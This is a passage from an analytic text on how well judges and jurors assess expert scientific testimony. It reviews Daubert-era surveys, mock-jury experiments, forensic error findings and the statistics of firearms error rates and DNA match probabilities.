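Some researchers have tested how well judges screen expert testimony by asking them to explain the Daubert factors or giving them flawed studies to rule on. Others have counted rulings in real cases. An experiment can show whether a judge notices a particular flaw, although it leaves out the lawyers who might point to it. A count of rulings shows what judges did in court, but nobody knows how many of the experts they excluded were wrong.

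### Judges explain the Daubert factors

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state court judges, about half of them from states that followed Daubert. The sample was random and the telephone interview had a 71% response rate, so the answers probably represent the state judges of the time fairly well.

Almost all the judges (91%) approved of gatekeeping, but only 52% felt that their education had prepared them for it. When asked how they would apply the factors, the judges had the most trouble with falsifiability (whether evidence could disprove a claim), which only 5% clearly understood, and error rates, which only 4% clearly understood.

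The result for error rates is more worrying than the one for falsifiability, because a judge who misunderstands error rates can't make much use of the most direct evidence of whether a method works. A judge could probably screen experts quite well without being able to define falsifiability, which is a concept from the philosophy of science.

The judges gave the most weight to general acceptance. They also disagreed about what the Supreme Court intended: 32% thought the Court meant to raise the threshold for admitting experts, 23% thought it meant to lower the threshold, 36% thought it meant to do neither, and the rest were unsure.

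Few of the judges asked the interviewers to define a term. In an earlier survey in three states, by Daniel Shuman and colleagues (1994), nearly 80% of judges said expert testimony was rarely too technical for them. This confidence is itself a problem, because a judge who doesn't realize he has misunderstood a statistic has no reason to ask for help.

### Judges rule on flawed studies

Some judges may be better at spotting a bad study than at explaining what makes a study bad. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested this with Florida state judges. The judges read about a hostile work environment lawsuit in which the plaintiff wanted a psychologist to testify about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behavior toward women.

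Some judges read about a sound version of the study. Others read a version with no control group, so the study could not show how the men would have behaved without the material. A third version had a confound, meaning the groups also differed in some other way that could explain the result. The last version left room for experimenter bias because the people running the study knew which result to expect. The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

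| Version of the study | Judges who would admit the testimony |
|---|---|
| Sound | 17% |
| No control group | 11% |
| Confound | 17% |
| Possible experimenter bias | 24% |

The judges were strict, but about equally so with the sound study and the flawed ones. The differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance, and the highest figure belongs to a flawed version. Whether the study had been published made no difference either. The judges did care about quality, since their rulings correlated with how valid they thought the study was, but they were poor at recognizing it.

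Scientific training helped judges a little. Trained judges rated the valid study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did. But they were no better at marking down a study for its missing control group or for possible experimenter bias.

Nineteen years later, Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera asked 111 judges whether they would admit a different kind of evidence, a psychologist's testimony about a person's intelligence (summarized in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*). In one version, the psychologist used a highly consistent test and had no expectation about the score. In another, she used the same test but expected a certain result. In the third, she used a test that gives inconsistent scores. The judges admitted the testimony at high rates in every version, and their ratings of its scientific quality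 did not differ between versions.

Neither experiment proves that judges can't tell good science from bad at all. If Chorn and Kovera divided their judges evenly, about 37 read each version, and an experiment that size would miss a real gap between 80% and 60% admission about half the time. But the rulings didn't follow the quality of the science in either experiment, even though the Florida judges rejected most of the evidence they saw and the later judges admitted most of what they saw.

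The better objection is that real judges get help from opposing lawyers, who can point out the flaw in their motion. That help depends on whether the lawyers spot it. Chorn and Kovera also tested 95 attorneys, who noticed when the intelligence test was inconsistent but not when the psychologist had expected a certain result. Neither flaw affected whether they would move to exclude her testimony. In a 2002 experiment that Kovera describes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, 95% of attorneys said they would file such a motion, whatever the quality of the study.

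If lawyers challenge nearly every expert, a judge learns nothing from the fact that an expert was challenged, for the same reason that the agreement of Goldman's follower adds no evidence to the word of the expert he follows. Only the content of the motion can help. The attorneys in these experiments had no scientist to advise them, so the results apply best to small cases and to criminal defendants without money. In large lawsuits, such as those over Roundup, both sides can pay someone to find the flaws.

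### The manual on the judge's shelf

Judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center (the research and education agency of the federal courts) produces with the National Academies. Its chapters introduce subjects such as statistics and epidemiology to readers who have never studied them. Since training helped the Florida judges with one flaw out of three, the manual seems likely to help somewhat, though reading a chapter provides much less instruction than training does.

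The fourth edition has a new chapter by Weisberg and Thanukos on how science works. According to criticism on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, they trace nearly all bad scientific conduct to manufacturing industry and leave out the steep rise in retractions. They also express doubt that science has a replication crisis, meaning that many published results fail to reappear when other researchers repeat the work. The blog does credit them with introducing readers to preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see the data.

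Such disputes matter because a judge who needs the manual is poorly equipped to check it. If a chapter makes industry studies look suspect, or published studies look more reliable than they are, the bias could affect many rulings at once. This is a form of Brewer's regress, but a milder one, because the manual is public, anyone can criticize it, as the blog does, and the parties can tell the judge where they think it is wrong.

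### What changed after Daubert

Although judges find it hard to recognize bad science, Daubert seems to have changed quite a lot in federal civil cases. In *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases*, a study for the research organization RAND, Dixon and Gill (2002) examined 399 federal district court opinions from 1980 to 1999. As Raloff reported in *Science News*, challenges to experts rose from about 20 a year in the early 1980s to nearly 150 a year by the late 1990s, while the number of cases rose by only 30%. After 1993 judges looked at reliability more closely, and a larger share of the challenges succeeded.

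The share of evidence that judges excluded later fell again. According to the same research, reported by UPI (2002), the fall is a sign that parties had started to offer better evidence. That is plausible, since lawyers who have seen colleagues' experts excluded will choose their own more carefully. But the exclusion rate would also fall if lawyers had learned to write better reports around the same opinions, or had begun to file weaker challenges.

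Surveys of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center suggest that judges became stricter. In 1991, 75% of judges said they had admitted all the expert evidence in their most recent civil trial with experts, compared with 59% in 1998. However, only 18% of the exclusions that judges reported in 1998 were for unreliability. Judges more often excluded testimony for other reasons, such as irrelevance or the witness's lack of qualifications. Some of the new strictness may therefore have had little to do with judging science.

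Databases of written opinions tend to overstate how often challenges to experts succeed. Judges usually explain why they exclude an expert, because the ruling may end the case and the losing party will appeal, but they may admit one without giving reasons, as in *EcoFactor*. This bias doesn't matter much when comparing one year with another, unless judges' habits in writing opinions also changed, as they may well have after a famous Supreme Court decision.

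### Does it matter which test a state uses?

Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, avoided written opinions and looked at the behavior of defense lawyers. When someone from another state sues a company in state court, the company can often move the case to federal court, which lawyers call removal. The federal judge then applies Daubert, even in a state whose own judges apply Frye. If defense lawyers believe that Daubert keeps out more of the plaintiffs' experts, they should remove more cases from Frye states. The measure is

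removal rate = tort cases removed to federal court / tort cases filed in state court.

(A tort case is a lawsuit over a wrong such as causing an injury.)

Removal rates change for many reasons, so Cheng and Yoon first compared Connecticut, which adopted Daubert in 1997, with New York, which kept Frye. Suppose that over the same years the removal rate fell from 5% to 4% in Connecticut and from 3% to 2.8% in New York. Whatever affected both states, such as a change in federal procedure, should account for about 0.2 points of Connecticut's fall. The remaining 0.8 points would be the estimated effect of its new test. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two states' removal rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

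They then compared eight Frye states with eight Daubert states from 1994 to 2000 and found no statistically significant effect in either study. They concluded that a state's choice of test "makes no difference in practice". Their explanation was that Daubert had made judges everywhere more alert to bad science, including those still officially applying Frye.

In *The Stricter Standard*, Jurs and DeVito (2013) used the same data, covering almost four million cases, and reached the opposite conclusion. In 13 states that kept Frye, removal rates rose after the federal courts adopted Daubert. When a state later adopted Daubert, removals fell, as one would expect if defendants no longer gained anything by moving to federal court. Jurs and DeVito argue that Cheng and Yoon miscalculated some removal rates. They also object that Cheng and Yoon combined states that adopted a Daubert-like test before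 the federal courts did with states that adopted one afterwards. The second objection is fair, because early adoption gave defendants a reason to stay in state court, while late adoption only removed a reason to leave.

Jurs and DeVito overstate their result when they call it unequivocal. A rise after 1993 could have other causes, and in 1997 Congress raised the minimum amount at stake for removal from $50,000 to $75,000. The data also measure only what defense lawyers expected, since they must normally decide on removal within 30 days, long before any judge has looked at an expert. The lawyers probably expected some advantage from Daubert, but a small one, because the effect disappears when researchers choose the states differently.

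In *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, Eric Helland and Jonathan Klick studied a large set of state court cases and found very little evidence that adopting Daubert changed the observable characteristics of the experts whom parties hired. This counts somewhat against the idea that Daubert drives bad experts out of the market. It isn't decisive, because the same expert may do more careful work when a judge will read it.

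### Rulings since the 2023 amendment

In 2024, the first full year under the amended Rule 702, judges excluded or limited the expert in about 46% of 159 rulings on damages experts in patent cases, according to *Patent damages* (2025) by the consulting firm Charles River Associates. The figure was about 41% in both 2022 and 2023.

With so few decisions, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five percentage points between two years, and even ten would be within the normal range. CRA concludes that the amendment has had no material effect and that judges treat it as a clarification. It quotes rulings from outside patent law in which judges wrote that they would have ruled the same way under the old text.

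The sample is also narrow. Five judges made about a third of the 1,314 rulings since 2015, so the figures depend heavily on those five. Patent damages experts are mostly economists and accountants, who together accounted for only 15% of the challenges in an older, broader study of Daubert motions described by Mondaq (2016). Medical witnesses accounted for 31% and engineering witnesses for 24%. The amendment might therefore have changed rulings on doctors and engineers without affecting CRA's figures. CRA also counts a ruling that excludes one paragraph of a report the same way as one that excludes the expert entirely.

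### The case for screening, and the limits of exclusion rates

Defenders of judicial screening can reply that its main benefits occur before any ruling. A lawyer who expects a challenge will avoid the scientist who says whatever the client needs. If no careful scientist supports the claim, the lawyer may turn the client away. Neither decision leaves a court record. A judge who does exclude an expert normally gives reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal and other judges can criticize. Nobody can correct a jury's unexplained verdict in the same way.

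The exclusion rate shows little about how well a judge screens experts. Suppose lawyers offer 100 experts, 40 of them unsound, and a fairly good judge excludes 80% of the unsound experts and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. The judge's exclusion rate is 38%. If lawyers stop offering 30 of the unsound experts after a few years, the rate falls to 20%, even though the judge screens just as accurately. A judge who excluded the same number of experts at random would have the same exclusion rate.

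| | Experts offered | Experts excluded | Exclusion rate | Unsound experts the jury hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge, at first | 100 | 38 | 38% | 8 |
| Good judge, after lawyers adapt | 70 | 14 | 20% | 2 |
| Judge who draws names | 100 | 38 | 38% | about 25 |

The good judge and the random judge exclude experts at the same rate at first, but the random judge admits three times as many unsound ones. The good judge's exclusion rate then falls by almost half, just as the screening starts to work best. To tell these situations apart, somebody would have to know which experts were sound, and courts need a gatekeeper because that is hard to know.

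Screening may also discourage good experts, whereas this defense of screening assumes that it mostly discourages bad ones. Defending an expert against a motion to exclude takes many hours of a lawyer's time, which in a small case could cost more than the claim is worth. The Florida judges would have excluded the sound study five times out of six, so a lawyer could not have been very confident that they would admit a careful expert. Wrongly admitting an expert also does harm, since people seem less critical of expert evidence when it is presented at trial, as *The Gatekeeper Effect* reports.

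Still, the deterrence argument seems right, though limited. Even a judge who evaluates science poorly can make experts state their data and reasons in advance, so the other side can challenge them.

### Stricter in civil cases than in criminal ones

In *Navigating Expert Reliability*, Risinger (2000) compared nearly 1,600 opinions that cited *Daubert* in its first six years with earlier opinions that cited *Frye* to see who had benefited from the new scrutiny. In the federal trial courts, the number of opinions had increased 34-fold in civil cases but only fivefold in criminal cases.

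Civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the government's. Criminal defendants challenged prosecution experts 67 times on appeal, and the prosecution prevailed in all but six. Only one of those six was a reversal because the appeals court found the expertise unreliable. Prosecutors usually won their own challenges to defendants' experts.

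Risinger feared a system that would protect civil defendants' money from bad science while letting people be convicted on equally bad evidence. This would be backwards because, in principle, the law treats a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrong civil judgment.

Counting appeals makes the gap between civil and criminal cases look somewhat larger than it is. The criminal appeals come mostly from defendants convicted by a jury, and appeals courts uphold most rulings on experts under the abuse-of-discretion standard. If a trial judge excluded a prosecution expert and the jury then acquitted, the prosecution could not appeal the acquittal, so the case would be missing from the count. But appeals courts defer to trial judges in civil cases too, so deference cannot explain why trial judges themselves ruled so differently in civil and criminal cases.

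In *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, Groscup and colleagues (2002) examined 693 appellate opinions in criminal cases and found no significant change after Daubert in how often courts admitted experts. They suggest that admission rates may depend on which party offers the expert, what type of lawyer the defendant has, and how strictly the appeals court reviews the ruling. Money probably explains a large part of these differences. Monsanto can hire several scientists to review a plaintiff's expert report, while a public defender with many other clients may have no expert.

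The later history of forensic science makes it hard to accept the more innocent explanation that government experts win because they are better, even though many work in public laboratories and don't depend on a particular client for their next fee.

### Forensic methods that courts admitted

Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld (2009) studied transcripts of 137 trials in which a forensic analyst testified for the prosecution against someone whom DNA tests later showed to be innocent. In 82 of them (60%), an analyst drew conclusions that misstated the scientific data or were not supported by any data. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts in 25 states, so the problem was not limited to a few bad witnesses. Defense lawyers rarely questioned the analysts about the invalid claims and rarely had an expert of their own.

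One common mistake concerned blood types. Suppose a stain from a rape contains fluids from both the victim and the attacker, and the laboratory finds only type A, the victim's type. Her fluids alone could explain that result, so the attacker could have any type. An analyst who tells the jury that the attacker belongs to the 40% of men with type A is presenting a result that excludes nobody as evidence against the defendant. A judge could learn to recognize this mistake in ten minutes if somebody pointed it out.

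Garrett and Neufeld looked only at proven wrongful convictions, so their 60% figure is not an estimate for trials in general. Most of the trials also took place before *Daubert*, so they are better evidence of the earlier, looser practice than of the reliability test.

In 2015 the FBI reported on testimony by its own examiners who had compared hairs under a microscope. By then it had reviewed 268 trials in which such testimony was used against the defendant, and it found erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96%. Thirty-three of those 257 defendants had been sentenced to death. Some examiners had said or implied that a hair came from one particular person. Others had given probabilities, although nobody knew how common the features of a hair were in the population. Jurors in these trials heard far stronger claims than the method could support, though the errors do not show that the defendants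 were innocent, or even that the hairs came from somebody else.

In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed forensic science and concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) examined which methods had passed proper validation studies, meaning tests on cases with known answers under realistic conditions. It accepted fingerprint comparison but warned that the error rate was higher than jurors would probably expect. It rejected bite-mark comparison and thought it unlikely ever to become valid. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, later reviewed bite-mark comparison and found no good support even for the assumption that skin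 accurately records the pattern of teeth.

In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra calls it an "unfortunate fact" that most courts had not departed from precedent in response to the two reports. Because judges can cite earlier rulings instead of examining a method themselves, even a long list of rulings that admit a method is weak evidence that it works.

Capra had first drafted a separate rule for forensic experts, with help from PCAST's Eric Lander. It would have required the prosecution, or any other proponent, to prove with empirical studies that the method was accurate and that the examiner could apply it. The drafting committee rejected the rule because it overlapped with Rule 702, because nobody had a clear definition of "forensic", and because it singled out one group of experts. When Capra turned to a ban on overstatement, he gave the committee a case digest,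 which indicated that forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about 25% of reported federal criminal cases.

The Justice Department answered that its guidelines already restrained its examiners. The guidelines forbid claims of a zero error rate, but they let an examiner announce a "source identification", which is supposed to mean less than a match. Capra had worked on evidence law for forty years, but he writes that he never understood the distinction, even after people explained it to him at four meetings, and he doubted that a juror would understand it better.

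### One firearms study, three error rates

Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. If an examiner sees enough agreement between the marks on two cartridge cases, she concludes that the same gun fired both. No fixed number of matching marks is required, so the conclusion depends on her judgment, and only a validation study can show how often such judgments are right.

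David Baldwin and colleagues (2014) ran the only firearms study that PCAST considered well designed at the time. They gave 218 examiners sets of cartridge cases from pistols of the same model. In 2,178 comparisons, the cartridge cases came from different guns, so "identification" was a wrong answer. The examiners made 22 false identifications, correctly excluded the gun 1,421 times, and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. The error rate depends almost entirely on how one counts the inconclusive answers.

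| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Counting "inconclusive" answers as correct assumes that the marks really were too unclear each time and that a good examiner would have said so. But under that rule, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to everything would have a perfect score.

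Leaving out the comparisons that examiners did not decide assumes that they would have done about as well on those if forced to decide. This is probably too optimistic, because people tend to avoid deciding when a comparison is hard.

Counting inconclusive answers as errors is too harsh. It assumes that the marks always contained enough information to exclude the gun, and it treats a cautious answer like a false identification, which could send an innocent person to prison. But the 34.8% figure does show, as the 1.0% figure does not, that if an innocent man's gun had been one of those in the study, an examiner would have cleared it only about 65% of the time.

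A juror can best judge an examiner's identification by how much more often examiners declare one when the guns are the same than when they are different. The study also included 1,090 comparisons from the same gun, and examiners declared an identification in 1,075 of them, or 98.6%. The rate for different guns was 1.0%, so the ratio is almost 100 to 1, which is strong evidence.

In this study, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 11 of the 1,090 same-gun comparisons (1.0%) and 735 of the 2,178 different-gun comparisons (33.7%). That answer was therefore about 33 times as likely when the guns were different, although jurors would naturally assume it favored neither conclusion. Some of the imbalance arises because certain laboratories do not let examiners exclude a gun just because the fine marks differ.

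The 1.0% is hard to apply to a real case for two more reasons. First, examiners in a study know that somebody will check their answers, and they may choose "inconclusive" more readily than they would at work. If at work they would have declared an identification in 5% of those 735 comparisons, the rate of false identifications would rise from 1.0% to 2.7%. Second, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications, so they were wrong in roughly 40% of their different-gun comparisons, while the other 213 were wrong in about one in a thousand. A defendant can't learn from the average which group the witness belongs to.

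In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled four to three that the judge at Kobina Abruquah's murder trial should not have let a firearms examiner testify without qualification that bullets from the crime scene came from Abruquah's revolver. It ordered a new trial. The judge had allowed the testimony under Frye, and allowed it again under Daubert after Maryland changed its test in 2020. The majority thought the research supported testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent or inconsistent with the revolver, but not a flat statement that the bullets came from it. Most American courts still admit firearms identification, often with some limit on how certain the examiner may sound.

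## Whether jurors notice a flawed method

When a judge admits testimony based on a flawed method, only the jurors can still discount it. Their verdict doesn't show whether they did, so most research on this question uses mock jurors, who read or watch a trial and give a verdict. Researchers randomly vary features of the trial.

### How a mock-jury experiment works

The researcher writes a mock trial in several versions that are identical except for one feature. For example, an expert might describe a sound study in one version and the same study with a flaw in another. The researcher randomly assigns each participant to one version. Participants then give a verdict and rate the evidence, for instance by marking from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that the expert's research is valid. If the flawed version gets clearly lower ratings on average, the flaw influenced the participants, whether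 or not they could have named it.

This design avoids the problem that nobody knows the right verdict in most real cases. The researcher only needs to know which version of the study is worse, and she knows that because she introduced the flaw herself.

These studies are less realistic than a trial because participants typically read a summary alone, in one sitting, and discuss it with nobody. This could make them look better or worse than real jurors. They can reread a passage that a juror would hear once, perhaps in the second week of a trial, but they also know that nobody will go to prison. In *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case*, which used written summaries, an overwhelming majority of the verdicts were guilty. The researchers suspected that some participants had picked what looked like the right answer because their verdict had no consequences.

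So the share of mock jurors who convict is a poor guide to what a real jury would do. Differences between versions are more reliable, since all the mock jurors worked under the same artificial conditions. But if nearly everyone convicts, even a serious flaw can do little to change the result.

Researchers can reduce some of the artificiality of these experiments, although nobody has found a way to imitate responsibility for a real defendant. *Individual versus group decision making*, an experiment on how people evaluate expert testimony alone and in groups, used a state's actual jury instructions and materials that lawyers had checked. Presenting testimony in writing also seems to matter less than one might fear. Pezdek and colleagues (2009) presented expert testimony about eyewitnesses in writing to some participants and on video to others, and got essentially the same pattern of results.

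Findings of no difference need the same caution here as in the experiments with judges. With 250 participants split among four versions, only about 62 people read each version, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. When researchers report that mock jurors did not notice a flaw, they have mostly shown that the jurors did not react strongly to it.

### Three flaws in one invented study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the fumes from a floor cleaner cause headaches. She randomly assigns 100 office workers to two identical rooms, one with its floor washed with the cleaner and the other with water. In the evening, a nurse who doesn't know who sat where asks everyone about headaches. Twenty of the 50 people in the room with the cleaner had one, compared with ten of the 50 in the other room. This is decent evidence that the fumes cause headaches.

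The researcher could spoil the study by leaving out the control group. If all 100 people sit in the room with the cleaner and 40 get headaches, perhaps 40 would have had a headache that day anyway.

She could also introduce a confound by putting the group with the cleaner in a windowless basement and the other group upstairs in a room with a view. The results are still 20 and 10, but now the basement may have caused the difference.

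The study could instead have experimenter bias. The rooms are identical, but the nurse knows who breathed the fumes and what the researcher expects to find. Without meaning to cheat, she may ask those people about headaches twice or count a stiff neck as a headache.

A missing control group is the easiest flaw to spot because the result is visibly incomplete, and a juror can find it by asking "compared with what?" A study with a confound reports results for both groups, so it looks complete. The expert may even mention the confound, such as testing one group in a basement, as a detail about where the work took place. A juror then has to connect that detail with the result and think of another explanation for it, although nothing in the testimony suggests a problem. To notice experimenter bias, a juror also has to know that honest people tend to find what they expect.

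### What mock jurors marked down

In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008) tested whether 248 jury-eligible adults noticed any of the three flaws. The participants read about a hostile work environment lawsuit much like the one Kovera and McAuliff had described to Florida judges, and the expert had again studied men's behavior toward women.

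In the sound version, some of the men saw sexualized advertisements and others saw ordinary ones, and then a woman who did not know which ads each man had seen interviewed them. In the version without a control group, all the men saw the sexualized advertisements. In the confounded version, one woman interviewed the men who had seen the sexualized advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so the men might have been reacting to the interviewer. In the version with experimenter bias, the interviewer knew what each man had seen.

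A missing control group was the only flaw that lowered participants' ratings of the evidence and the expert compared with the sound version. None of the flaws changed their verdicts.

Jurors do not always notice even a missing control group. In *Juror need for cognition and sensitivity to methodological flaws in expert evidence*, McAuliff reports two experiments with people who had come for jury duty in South Florida. He and Kovera published an article under the same title in 2008. In one experiment, with 162 participants, those who scored high on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking, rated the evidence better and found the defendant liable more often when the study had a control group. Low scorers did not distinguish between the two versions. In the other experiment, with 252 participants, a confound, experimenter bias and the size of the expert's sample made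 no difference.

McAuliff later tested the same three flaws with 223 Californians, who read about a criminal case. A man was accused of sexually touching his ten-year-old stepdaughter, and a psychologist for the defense described his study of how misleading questions affect children's memory. In the confounded version, one group of children answered neutral questions about the main events and the other answered misleading questions about minor details. Worse answers from the second group could therefore have come from the misleading questions or from the details being harder to remember. As before, participants rated only the study without a control group significantly lower than the sound one, and the flaws did not change their verdicts.

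The participants also answered questions about what they had read. Of those who read the confounded version, 86% correctly reported that only the children who heard misleading questions were asked about minor details. Of those who read the version with experimenter bias, 90% knew that the interviewer had been told what to expect. Most participants therefore knew the facts that made the study unsound but apparently did not see why those facts mattered.

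These results do not establish that jurors fail to notice confounds. In the criminal case, the ratings of the confounded and biased studies did not differ significantly from those of either the sound study or the study without a control group, so they may well lie somewhere in between. The effect of the missing control group was also small, so the contrast between the flaw that jurors notice and the ones they miss is less sharp than a summary of the results suggests.

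### Sample size, preregistration and replication

The most recent test, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026), used different signs of a study's quality. In online experiments, 180 lay people and 180 people with doctorates read short criminal cases in which the defense lawyer cited a study of memory. In one case, police had questioned a suspect's 16-year-old son, and the lawyer cited research on how suggestive questions distort testimony. The researchers varied whether the study had about ten participants or about 1,000, and whether it was preregistered. In a separate experiment, they varied whether it was an original study, a replication or a meta-analysis (which combines the results of many studies).

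Lay people noticed the sample size. On a 100-point scale, their confidence in the findings averaged 68 for large studies and 53 for small ones in one experiment, and 65 and 54 in the other. Preregistration did not affect their confidence, which averaged 60 with or without it. Lay people also trusted an original study as much as a replication or a meta-analysis, whereas people with doctorates trusted the original study less.

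The result for sample size seems to conflict with McAuliff's. It also seems to conflict with older findings, cited in Palo Alto University's summary, that people without instruction don't realize small samples are more prone to error. The study's design probably explains much of the discrepancy. One sample was a hundred times as large as the other, and each participant read the same case with both sample sizes, so the difference was hard to miss. A juror typically hears about a study once and has to judge without help whether its sample was small. The participants had also studied a glossary of research terms and passed a test on it, which makes their indifference to preregistration more striking.

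The studies' quality did not affect how guilty participants thought the suspect was. Lay people's average guilt rating was about 50 out of 100, and those with more confidence in the research gave barely lower ratings. This could be reasonable, since someone who already believes that suggestive questions distort memory doesn't need a study of 1,000 people to show it, and will care more about what the police asked. Every version of the cases also included research, so the experiment can't show whether the research influenced anyone's view of guilt at all.

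Still, in these experiments, flaws often lower ratings without changing verdicts. One likely reason is that a verdict is a yes-or-no answer based on all the evidence, so a modest loss of confidence in one witness rarely changes it. A party can therefore lose because of a flawed study even when jurors trust the expert less.

### Match probabilities and error rates

Hans reports that jurors name statistics and probability estimates among the hardest parts of their task. Her sources include reviews by Vidmar and Diamond (2001) and by Ivković and Hans (2003).

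Suppose DNA from a crime scene matches the defendant, and the random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person would match, is 1 in 1,000. A juror may conclude that there is only a 0.1% chance that the DNA came from someone else. This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. If 100,000 other people could have left the DNA, about 100 of them would match too. With no other evidence, the chance that it came from the defendant is about 1 in 101, or 1%.

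The opposite mistake, the defense attorney's fallacy, is to dismiss the match as meaningless because 100 other people would also match. The match has still reduced the field from about 100,000 people to about 100.

A juror avoids both mistakes by combining the match with the other evidence:

odds after the match = odds before the match × 1 / m,

where m is the random match probability. If the other evidence makes the odds 1 to 10 that the defendant left the DNA, a match with m = 1/1,000 raises them to 100 to 1, or 99%. If the odds were 1 to 100,000, the same match raises them only to 1 to 100. The match can therefore be close to decisive in one case and weak in another.

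The formula assumes that the laboratory never makes a mistake. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match with probability e, the multiplier is roughly 1 / (m + e). Suppose m, the probability of a chance match, is one in a billion and e is one in 1,000. The match then multiplies the odds by about 1,000, and a juror who considers only the one in a billion overrates the match by a factor of a million. Once chance matches are much rarer than laboratory errors, making them even rarer barely strengthens the evidence.

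Mock jurors respond to these considerations, but not very reliably. They distinguish higher match probabilities from lower ones. Jason Schklar and Shari Diamond (1999) found that people's existing beliefs about laboratory errors and tampering affected how much weight they gave a DNA match. Jurors are right to allow for error, but their general impression of laboratories is a poor substitute for a measured error rate. Even a measured rate can mislead, as the 1% rate for firearms examiners could.

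How an expert words a probability also matters. People find a match more impressive when the expert gives the probability of a coincidental match as 0.001 than as the equivalent 1 in 1,000. In research by Ellen Peters and colleagues on the risk of releasing a psychiatric patient, people who were bad with numbers were less likely to recognize that "10 out of 100" and "10%" mean the same thing. An expert can thus make the same evidence look stronger or weaker without saying anything false.

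### Jurors in real cases

People who have studied real juries are usually more optimistic. For the Arizona Jury Project, Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 civil juries. Arizona lets jurors submit written questions to witnesses, and these jurors submitted 257 to experts. Only 5.8% of the questions were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. Diamond saw this as evidence that jurors think about the content of testimony, whereas Brewer's argument assumes they must fall back on superficial signs.

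The low share of questions about credentials is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers normally cover an expert's credentials at the start of the testimony, leaving jurors little to ask. The Arizona recordings are more convincing, since they show jurors discussing credentials but also trying to work out whether the experts' testimony was accurate. Jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. Kovera and colleagues reported in 1997 that jurors seldom discuss the expert when they deliberate, but the Arizona recordings deserve more weight because those jurors were deciding a real case.

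Lempert reviewed thirteen complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, including disputes over trade secrets, polluted groundwater and asbestos. He rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. Other researchers have found that judges and juries disagree about as often in complex trials as in simple ones. If jurors often went wrong because they didn't understand the evidence, we would expect them to disagree with judges more often in complex trials.

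A jury can pass Lempert's test without having understood the science, because a verdict for either side may be defensible when the evidence is close. As with Kalven and Zeisel's figures, agreement between a judge and a jury doesn't show that either understood it.

### Paying attention and missing the flaw

The Arizona researchers examined whether jurors engage with what experts say, whereas McAuliff tested whether jurors trust a study less when its method is flawed. Both findings can be right. The Californians who remembered the details of the confounded study had paid close attention to it. On a real jury, they might have discussed it at length, asked the psychologist good questions about his interviews, and still accepted his conclusion.

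One of the two verdicts that Lempert found hard to defend seems to have come about this way. Several plaintiffs had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos, in varying degrees, and their expert testified that it gets worse over time. The defense called nobody to explain that the disease varies, and the jurors awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. Hans reasonably attributes this mistake to the defense lawyers' strategy, not to the jurors. But the case also suggests that jurors who take an expert seriously may not ask, unprompted, whether a general statement applies to each plaintiff.

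Deliberation should help most with flaws that many people can recognize. Hans and colleagues showed mock jurors a video of a trial with conflicting testimony about mitochondrial DNA, and tested their understanding before and after they deliberated. People with less formal education understood less at first and gained the most from deliberating. Checklists and notebooks with the experts' slides also improved understanding.

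In a national survey, 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. If jurors were a random sample of adults, a jury of twelve would almost certainly include somebody who could explain it to the rest. Now suppose that only 5% of adults would recognize a confound when an expert describes one (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of twelve jurors would do so is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

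For a jury of six, which is common in state civil trials, it is 26%. That juror would still have to persuade the others, although the Arizona recordings suggest they would listen.

Scientific knowledge doesn't guarantee that a juror will judge a study fairly. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) described two studies to supporters and opponents of the death penalty, one that found it deters crime and one that did not. Each group found the study that agreed with its view more convincing. State court judges and law students showed a similar bias in later research. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that more scientifically literate people were more biased about climate change. A juror who can recognize a confound may therefore look for one mainly in studies whose conclusions he dislikes.

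Lawyers help choose the jurors, so a jury is not a random sample. In *Hardeman*, the Roundup case, prospective jurors had to say whether they or anyone close to them had training in epidemiology, statistics or toxicology. Some lawyers want jurors with this training, while others worry that one knowledgeable juror will dominate the discussion. A lawyer whose expert relies on a weak study has a reason to keep a trained juror off.

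## How credentials, confidence and satisfying explanations move jurors

A juror who can't tell whether a study has a confound still has to decide how far to trust the expert who describes it. The juror can judge her by source cues, which are features of the witness rather than of the evidence, such as where she studied, how often she testifies and whether she seems sure of herself. Brewer thought jurors had little else to judge by. Psychologists who study persuasion have a theory that predicts when he is right.

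### Two ways to judge a message

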